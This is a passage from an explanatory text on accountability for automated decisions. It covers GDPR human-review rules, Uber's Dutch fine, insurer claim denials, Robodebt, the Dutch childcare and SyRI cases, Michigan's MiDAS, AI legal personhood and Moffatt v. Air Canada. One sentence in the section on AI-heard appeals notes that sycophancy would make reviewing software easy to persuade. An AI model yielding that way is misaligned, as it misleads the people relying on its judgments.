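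It may seem unfair to pursue the detective when the software made the false match. In 2016, the researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. According to *Shaping Our Tools*, Elish argues that people bear a disproportionate share of the responsibility when automated systems fail, and that responsibility should instead depend on how much control each party had.

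By that standard, Detective Kilmer is a poor example of a crumple zone, if the allegations are true. Osorio alleges that department policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. Kilmer could have checked where Osorio was when someone presented the cheque, and nothing in the complaint suggests that the software or his employer prevented him from doing so.

A Cigna doctor had much less control than the company over the denials she signed. Cigna had chosen the list, designed the batches and measured her output. She could refuse to sign, but she could not have examined 121,000 files. The patients sued Cigna rather than its doctors, so the blame went to the party with more control. Still, a signature can be useful to an organisation even if the person signing never catches a mistake, because the organisation can say that a professional made the decision.

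### When does a human's involvement count?

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human involvement, give their side and contest the decision.

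A company could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to press a button. In draft guidance published in March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, argued that this doesn't count as human involvement. Under the guidance, PPC Land reports, a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case warrants.

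The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 had closed off another way around Article 22 of the GDPR by treating a credit score as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the credit agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that a member of its staff had made the decision. The score therefore still falls under Article 22 when a bank employee signs the refusal but nearly always follows the score.

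Judges in the Netherlands had applied a similar test to the work of human reviewers a few months earlier. Drivers, most of them British, had challenged Uber in Amsterdam after the company removed them from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or how qualified they were. In related rulings on the same day, the court ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to tell drivers more about how the companies used their data.

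The test in these cases depends on what the human contributed, so a company can't pass it just by naming a reviewer. It has to keep evidence of her reviews, including how often her conclusions differed from the software's.

### The 171 drivers

A separate case against Uber began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection regulator on behalf of drivers whom Uber had cut off from its platform. The complaint, which it expanded in 2021, covered 171 drivers. The Dutch regulator took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains.

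The Dutch authority dealt with the several issues in the complaint one at a time. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for the automated decisions. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that this is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine.

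The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings and cut off their accounts without any human involvement. The software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, if the ratings stayed low, removed them permanently, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income".

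Uber disputes the finding and the size of the fine. It says it never automated permanent removals, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and drivers could dispute them. It also says few people were affected, since it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The figure of 126 covers only one of the five years and one kind of decision. It leaves out temporary suspensions, and the authority has not published a total. But the disagreement over permanent removals matters because these harm drivers most. Nobody outside the case can settle it without seeing who handled each removal and when. If Uber has records showing that reviewers read the files and sometimes reinstated drivers, it has a good answer to that part of the case.

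Verdier objected that nobody had looked at the decisions before they took effect. The right to dispute a suspension is a weaker answer to this, because a driver whom the software suspends on Friday evening loses the weekend's fares even if staff reinstate him on Monday.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. The fine may be overturned. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced has been annulled or is under legal challenge. The authority says that Uber has stopped the practice, so the drivers have achieved something even if the fine is overturned. They receive none of the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

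### The trouble of appealing

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency because of persistent bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records contained no earlier diagnosis of vitamin D deficiency, although such a diagnosis generally requires a test.

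Van Terheyden then used his right to an outside review. A doctor who didn't work for Cigna read his records and found the test justified. Cigna paid seven months after the test, and Van Terheyden had the advantage of being a doctor himself. In an internal document that ProPublica obtained, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Many people would rather pay $135 than spend months arguing. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, said that patients "will grumble but still write a check".

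Others don't know they can object. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to human involvement when an automated system makes a decision about them, according to PPC Land.

### A 90 percent reversal rate

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program built by its subsidiary naviHealth. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

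Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to override their doctors. They also alleged that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

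UnitedHealth said at the time that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It described the program as a guide to the care a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This defence depends on whether staff can depart from the program's prediction. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, points to internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the prediction, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

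For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If staff had to meet the target only on average, they could give one patient more time, but only by finding another who could leave early. A reviewer needs to be free to disagree with the program. An employee who risks discipline for departing from it doesn't have that freedom, even if the program is a guide in the sense that a person makes the final decision.

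The 90 percent figure covers only denials that patients appealed, and nobody knows how many of the others were wrong. It therefore doesn't support the claim, which people have made, that the program has a 90 percent error rate. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal than patients with weak ones. Patients may also win because they supply new information or because the insurer decides the claim isn't worth contesting.

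But appeals corrected few of the mistakes under almost any assumption. Take 100,000 denials. If 0.2 percent of patients appeal, there are 200 appeals, and 180 succeed. Suppose that only 5 percent of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. That leaves 4,990 mistakes, so the appeals corrected 180 out of 5,170, or about 3.5 percent. In general:

share of mistakes corrected = (a × r) ÷ (a × r + (1 − a) × e)

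Here a is the share of denials that people appeal, r is the share of appeals that succeed, and e is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The formula counts every successful appeal as a corrected mistake, so it may overstate how well appeals correct errors.

In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of these denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded.

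| Share of unchallenged denials that were wrong | Mistakes corrected, nH Predict as alleged | Mistakes corrected, Medicare Advantage in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The same as among appeals | 0.2% | 12% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 35% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 69% |

If 12 percent of people appeal, the share of mistakes that appeals correct depends heavily on the unknown error rate among unchallenged decisions, but if only 0.2 percent appeal, that rate hardly matters. Appeals against nH Predict would have corrected at least half the mistakes only if fewer than about one in 550 unchallenged denials were wrong.

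An insurer or regulator could estimate fairly cheaply what share of unchallenged denials are wrong. It could have independent doctors review 400 of them, picked at random, and the result would usually be within about five percentage points of the true rate. If many were wrong, the insurer could reopen the rest without waiting for anyone to appeal.

The lawsuit hasn't yet established whether the allegations are true. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* reports that UnitedHealth must face some of the claims under state law. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

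In August UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that this request came more than a year late. The patients had not yet asked the court to let them represent everyone affected. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had moved the deadline for their expert evidence on that question to September. Nearly three years after the suit began, the court still had not decided whether the suit could proceed as a class action. That decision matters because a class action could help the patients who never appealed.

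### Could AI hear the appeals?

If few people appeal because appeals take months, software that answered within a minute might correct many more mistakes. A language model could read a patient's whole file, which Cigna's doctors reportedly did not, and a scorecard would not influence it. It could also review every denial automatically, so nobody would have to appeal.

Diakopoulos argues in *Arguing with AI* (2026) that AI systems can't and shouldn't settle such disputes. He distinguishes an explanation, which gives the facts behind a decision, from a justification, which gives the reasons why it was acceptable. If a bank rejects a loan application because the applicant's debts are too high relative to her income, that fact is the explanation. The justification is that the bank's lending policy limits debt relative to income to protect people from debts they can't afford.

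A loan applicant might say that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts, or she might accept the figure and argue that a rule on fair lending should override the bank's policy. To deal with the second kind of challenge, a human reviewer needs access to the reasons that are supposed to justify the output and the authority to act on them, according to work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman that Diakopoulos cites.

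His argument is more convincing for disputes about policy than about facts. If the applicant sends a statement showing she paid off a debt, software can check it and recalculate the ratio as well as a clerk can. But if she argues the limit is unfair, someone with authority over the bank's policy has to decide whether to change it.

A second model may not provide an independent check, since it may rely on the same false record as the first. Human reviewers can lack independence too. The doctor who heard van Terheyden's first appeal worked for Cigna, as did the doctor who had denied the claim, and upheld the denial for a poor reason. The reviewer who reversed it worked outside the company and looked at van Terheyden's medical records. For correcting an individual mistake, independence and fresh evidence may matter more than whether the reviewer is human.

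Insurers could use software to speed up appeals without giving it the last word by letting it decide only in the person's favour. The insurer would pay at once if the software found that the denial was wrong, and would otherwise send the case to a human who has the file, the time and the authority to disagree. Automatic approval is already routine, and patients rarely object to it. Cigna says that it designed PxDx partly to approve correctly coded claims faster.

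This arrangement would cost money, because some people would win appeals they should have lost. Sycophancy would make the software easier to persuade, and claimants would soon use chatbots to write their appeals. An insurer could limit these losses by requiring documents rather than arguments and having staff check a random sample of the approvals. The human reviewers might also begin to assume that any case the software passed to them deserved to lose. To guard against this automation bias, the insurer could send them some appeals that the software would have granted, without telling them which ones.

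## What happened when governments automated accusations against benefit claimants?

In the 2010s, several governments built systems under which benefit claimants who ignored a letter, or never received it, could be held liable for thousands in debt that didn't exist. A government normally has to prove that someone owes it money, but these systems treated a mismatch between two databases as sufficient proof and left the claimant to disprove the debt.

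The best-documented examples are from Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, because courts and official inquiries later examined them in detail. The software ranged from a program that did simple division to a model that learned from past cases.

### How Robodebt created debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so claimants reported their earnings every two weeks. The tax office had the total that each employer had paid them, which might cover a whole year. Robodebt spread this total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the claimant had reported. If earning that average would have reduced her benefit, the system treated the reduction as an overpayment.

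Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman has no work for the first half of the year and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports that it paid her $26,000 that year, without saying when she started.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
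| What she earned each fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| What she earned according to the average | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | $50 | Not claimed |
| Supposed overpayment each fortnight | $450 | $0 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of $5,850 (13 × $450). The calculation would have been right only if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, and many people claim benefits because their work is irregular. Professor Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, noticed the problem in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

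The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from Justice Murphy's 2021 Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, which approved a first settlement with the victims. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

### Finding payslips from five years ago

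Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, and they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the claimant's employer for details. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described the change in its 2023 report, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Under Robodebt, the department planned to check 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little work by its own staff as possible. Checking that many at the old rate would have taken more than forty years.

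The department passed this work to claimants. It told them by letter to explain the mismatch online, and if they didn't, it used the average. It could also add a 10 percent penalty. Some of the earnings dated back five years, although the department had advised people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some claimants were too embarrassed to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits.

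Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. In 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department, so it had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages nobody had checked.

Even claimants who responded could make things worse for themselves. The website asked them to confirm their employer's name and how much it had paid them. The woman in the example would truthfully confirm that she had earned $26,000, and nobody would warn her that the department would average that amount. If she didn't pay the $5,850, the government could send debt collectors, keep her tax refund or take the money from her bank account.

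### Twenty-nine lost cases

Claimants who appealed could win. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected income averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. The government kept using the method for another two and a half years without asking a court to overrule the tribunal.

Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions, so the next claimant could not easily learn that others had already won the same argument. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the important decisions and alerting senior officials to them. Other institutions also give way on individual complaints while keeping a system running. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) lists strategic concession and delay among the ways institutions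 resist accountability.

The Royal Commission found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the office that oversees government lawyers had also failed to hinder the scheme.

A court case finally stopped the scheme. Deanna Amato, one of the people accused, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. On 27 November 2019, before a judge ruled on the arguments, the government agreed to a declaration that the debt was invalid. Gordon Legal, a law firm working on a no-win, no-fee basis, had started a class action eight days earlier. In May 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected.

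The government still fought the class action. Its lawyers admitted that averages could not prove a debt, but argued that the government could keep money from anyone who turned out to have been overpaid. This would have made victims argue about their old earnings again. The government settled for A$112 million in November 2020, on the first day of the trial.

### What the officials had known

When Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that, given a choice between "a stuff-up (even a massive one) and a ...", one should usually choose the stuff-up.

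Two years later the Royal Commission, which the Labor party had promised before winning the 2022 election, was much harsher, finding "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In late 2014, government lawyers had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 included advice that the law would need to change. But by early March the proposal for the cabinet said no new law was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

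The Royal Commission could reach this conclusion because it had far better access to evidence. Murphy, who was deciding whether to approve a settlement, had only the material the two sides chose to put before him. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and questioned 115 witnesses in public.

Its findings led to a second settlement, which a court approved in June 2026 and which will give about 125,000 victims a total of A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September the government said it would exempt the payments from tax and make them before the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

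SBS News puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure closely matches the withdrawn debts plus the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government had no right to claim. Still, the budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Which officials faced consequences?

The Royal Commission put its recommendations about individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing any trials. The government released the chapter in 2026. It had asked the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, a legal professional body and the public service to investigate, and all four have finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

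In September 2024 the public service's own inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could recommend penalties only for those still in the public service. The Royal Commission had foreseen this problem and recommended allowing formal disciplinary findings against people who had left.

According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) considered whether to investigate five officials and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began. It at first decided not to, and reversed that decision only after its inspector criticised how the commission's head had handled a conflict of interest.

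NACC (2026) published the results on 11 March 2026, almost eleven years after the cabinet approved the scheme. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at another department who were helping to prepare the cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. ACOSS (2026), Australia's main welfare council, noted that the NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and the former department head Kathryn Campbell.

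Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted based on these findings. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a criminal court could not hear key admissions people made during the investigation. An inquiry that can force people to answer questions is good at finding out what happened, but a prosecutor often can't use those answers against them, which is part of why the victims got an explanation but no prosecution.

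Robodebt's victims got an unusually full account of what happened and substantial compensation. The people who misled others about the scheme lost their reputations, but nobody has gone on trial.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and later checked whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. Unlike Robodebt, the model used machine learning. Its developers trained it on earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and it estimated how likely each new one was to contain a mistake.

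One factor in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Foreign parents living in the country legally could be entitled to the benefit, so the tax authority needed to know about their right of residence, not their nationality. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model gave no reasons for the scores, so they knew only that something might be wrong with an application.

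The tax authority, not the model, decided how much people had to repay, and its all-or-nothing rule caused much of the harm. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,000. A mother should have paid the other €2,000 but could prove payments of only €1,800. If the authority had reduced her benefit in proportion, she would have repaid €167, but under the all-or-nothing rule she had to repay the full €10,000.

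Parents had to produce contracts, invoices and bank statements, and a missing document could cost them the whole year's benefit. The tax authority also ruled that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from the usual instalment plans. Families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

Appeals helped even less than in Australia, because for years the judges agreed with the tax authority. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that year. Two members of parliament and a few journalists kept asking questions until the authority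 could no longer defend its account.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice". It criticised the government, parliament for passing such harsh rules, and the courts for upholding them. The government resigned in January 2021, the same month prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The resignation was a rare and public sanction, but a mild one for the prime minister, Mark Rutte, who won the election two months later and stayed in office.

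The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In April 2022 it added €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of people suspected of fraud. The fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so they did more to record the wrongdoing officially than to punish anyone.

The government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those with larger losses. Working out who qualified has taken years. By 2025 almost 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognised more than 40,000, but many were still waiting for a decision on their remaining losses. Some had to reconstruct old debts from files that the tax authority held. By then Palmen had become the junior minister in charge of compensation.

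### Forty thousand fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It used fixed rules to compare what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. When the two didn't match, the agency sent a questionnaire to the claimant's account on its website and gave her ten days to reply. Many claimants had found work by then and no longer checked their accounts. If a claimant didn't reply, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud without anyone looking at her case.

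MiDAS could also make the same mistake as Robodebt. Employers reported wages for each quarter, and the software sometimes spread them evenly over its weeks. Someone who lost her job halfway through a quarter could therefore appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

Michigan used its system to accuse people of fraud, not just of owing money, as Australia had. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a difference between two databases can't show. The accusation was also far more expensive for claimants, because the penalty was four times the disputed amount. A person who had supposedly received $1,000 too much owed $5,000 before interest, and the agency could collect it from her wages and tax refunds.

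The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. About 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 decisions that the computer had made alone were wrong. The often-cited figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 of these cases. In another group of about 22,600 cases, where staff had played a part, 44 percent of the decisions were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't establish how much the staff helped, but the 44 percent error rate shows that involving a person was far from enough to prevent wrong decisions.

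In September 2015, people the agency had wrongly accused took it to court. Michigan argued first that they had waited too long and later that they could not claim damages for breaches of the state constitution. The claimants won on the main point in the Michigan Supreme Court in both 2019 and 2022. The agency's director had moved to another state job in 2017. The state then agreed to pay $20 million after the second ruling, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024. The lawsuit had lasted more than eight years, about four times as long as the agency had been making automated findings.

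### Was the software too complex?

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed arithmetic | A model that learned from past cases chose the files, and a fixed rule set the debt | Fixed rules |
| What claimants had to prove | Their earnings each fortnight, up to five years earlier | Every childcare payment for the year | That a mismatch wasn't fraud |
| What stopped it | A test case | Press and parliamentary pressure, and a change of course by the highest court | The agency, after the first lawsuit |
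| Time until then | Over four years | Over six years | Almost two years |
| Consequences for those in charge | Two corruption findings and some disciplinary action | The government resigned | The director changed jobs |

Complexity was not the main cause. Anyone with a calculator could have checked a Robodebt debt, and the rule that ruined Dutch parents fits in one sentence. The system that cut disabled people's home care in Arkansas also followed fixed rules. Machine learning did make the Dutch case worse in one respect, because it used nationality to calculate risk scores and staff couldn't see the reasons for them. But if the tax authority had picked the same families by hand and applied the same rule, it would have sent them the same bills.

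Automation mattered mainly because it reduced the work needed to accuse someone. When Australian officials had to spend hours on each file, their department had a reason to pursue only strong cases. Robodebt removed most of that work, but claimants still had to find their old payslips. An agency in this position can make hundreds of thousands of weak accusations and profit from them, as long as enough people pay or fail to reply.

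The Royal Commission recommended that government departments publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that a public body have the power to audit them. The audit power would probably help more with a system like Robodebt, because experts and tribunal members already understood by 2017 what was wrong with averaging but could not make the government stop.

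A simpler safeguard would be to return the burden of proof to the government. If the Australian department had needed evidence of what a claimant earned in a particular fortnight before demanding money, most of the false debts could not have arisen, however bad the software was. The department would have had to do more work and would have recovered fewer genuine overpayments, but the law already required it to accept both.

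### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

In February 2020, while the childcare scandal was still unfolding, a court in The Hague stopped another Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI combined government records on matters such as work, taxes, debts, housing and health insurance to find people who might be committing benefit fraud. It produced lists of people to investigate but did not impose debts. Local authorities had used it only in neighbourhoods with high rates of poverty, crime and benefit claims.

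The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree but refused to reveal how it worked, saying fraudsters might exploit the information. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that they could not check how the risk model worked or whether anyone had validated it, and that people could not defend themselves against it. They held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

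The claimants challenged the law that authorised SyRI, so the state had to justify the whole system. They won partly because they did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. A claimant in Australia or Michigan who objected to her own debt could win her case without changing the system.

A coalition of civil society groups had worked towards this ruling for more than three years. It asked for documents in late 2016, received very little, and sued in March 2018. It also recruited two well-known writers as claimants so they could discuss the case on television. The publicity prompted questions in parliament and protests in Rotterdam, where the mayor cancelled a SyRI project before the court hearing.

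SyRI did not seem to be much use either. Officials in Eindhoven had to work around the system for half of their project and didn't use it for the other half. In Capelle aan den IJssel, investigators learned nothing from it that they had not already learned by other means.

Parliament could have discovered most of these problems before anyone used SyRI. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which both advise on new laws, had warned that the plans were too broad. But in 2014 both chambers passed the legislation without a debate, apparently because it looked like a technical aid to administration. In Australia, ministers had received a legal warning, but the cabinet proposal left it out.

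A lawsuit is a poor substitute for that missing debate. The judges in The Hague could decide whether the SyRI law respected privacy, but they declined to say whether the state should search poor neighbourhoods for fraud this way, because that is a political question. In April 2020 the ministry announced that it would not appeal and intended to build a new system.

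## Who can be punished when an AI system does harm?

None of the ministers and officials who ran Robodebt went on trial, but its victims could at least name them. When software acts with less direction from people, everyone involved may plausibly deny having decided anything. Some philosophers and legislators have therefore asked whether the software itself could be punished.

### What would it mean to punish software?

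A legal sanction can compensate the victim, discourage people from repeating the harm, stop the offender from causing more harm, or express condemnation. Software can't compensate anyone, because it owns nothing and isn't a legal person that a victim could sue.

Deterrence works on someone who expects a loss and wants to avoid it. Developers train models with numerical "rewards" and "penalties", but these adjust the software and don't take away anything it owned. A language model may write a more careful answer if a user threatens to delete it, but the threat works as an instruction, since it is equally effective if the user is bluffing.

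Switching software off stops it from doing more harm, at least until the company installs another copy. While the software is off, the company bears the loss, because it can't use or sell its product. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems could have interests that punishment might damage, but even if they could, punishing a system wouldn't compensate the victim.

### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

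In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour after it is sold, neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict or control what it does. He concluded that it would be unjust to blame either of them, so society must give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

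A company can be blamed for harm its AI system does even though, as Matthias rightly said, nobody can predict everything a learning system will do. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor it will bite, but people still blame her for letting it run loose because she knows that dogs bite. A company that puts a chatbot on its website similarly knows that chatbots sometimes give false answers. The law can also make the company pay without proof of fault, as Cooper and colleagues recommend for some harms. Some of the worst cases involved no unpredictable behavior, including Robodebt, whose arithmetic worked exactly as officials had designed it.

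In 2016, the legal philosopher John Danaher described a different problem, which he called the "retribution gap". After a serious wrong, people often want a wrongdoer to suffer, and money doesn't satisfy that wish. But a robot can't deserve to suffer, and its makers may not deserve to either if they took reasonable care. Danaher worried that people would punish scapegoats instead, though he also saw that opponents of retributive punishment might welcome the gap.

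Juries can express anger at a company through punitive damages, as in the Tesla crash case, where the jury added $200 million to the compensation. If the award stands, the money will come from shareholders, few of whom had any say over Autopilot, so the retribution is rather indirect. But Danaher's retribution gap exists only where no person behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, so it doesn't include the two officials whom investigators found corrupt over Robodebt.

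### Should software become a legal person?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. The idea has a precedent, since companies are already legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. If each robot had a compulsory fund, a victim could claim from it without working out which of the robot's many contributors was at fault.

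More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had pointed out in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to escape their own liability. If every self-driving car had been a legal person with a fund of $1 million, the fund would have covered less than 3 percent of the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes for the Key Largo crash. The victims would still have needed to sue the manufacturer. If the law lets them do that, making the car a legal person adds little that compulsory insurance wouldn't.

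In 2020 the European Parliament reversed its position and said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it. In 2024 two academics, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, revived part of the idea for future systems that pursue goals of their own. They would let such systems own property and make contracts, which would give them something to lose. This could deter the systems from doing harm, but only if they value what they own.

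The law already has ways to hold the people who make or use a machine responsible for the harm it causes. Employers answer for what their staff do at work, owners for their animals, and manufacturers for defective products. New EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product. So a victim who can identify the responsible company rarely needs to sue the software. The harder problem is usually getting that company to accept responsibility.

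### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. The answer linked to a page where the airline stated that customers couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada didn't pay the refund.

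Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up this argument as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his, though people often attribute it to the airline.

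Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada could not explain why customers should trust its bereavement page more than its chatbot, or why they should check one against the other. Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if a human had given the advice, because companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

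To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given wrong information, and that relying on it was reasonable and had cost money. None of this required knowing how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never explained to the tribunal. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, but Air Canada produced neither the contract terms it relied on nor evidence of the correct fare, and Rivers held both omissions against the airline.

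He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. His decision sets out the arithmetic, so anyone can check it, unlike the Houston teachers' scores. He seems to have made two slips of $10 each, both at Moffatt's expense.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was trivial for an airline. But Moffatt won without a lawyer, about fifteen months after buying the first ticket.

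### Is Workday an employer's agent?

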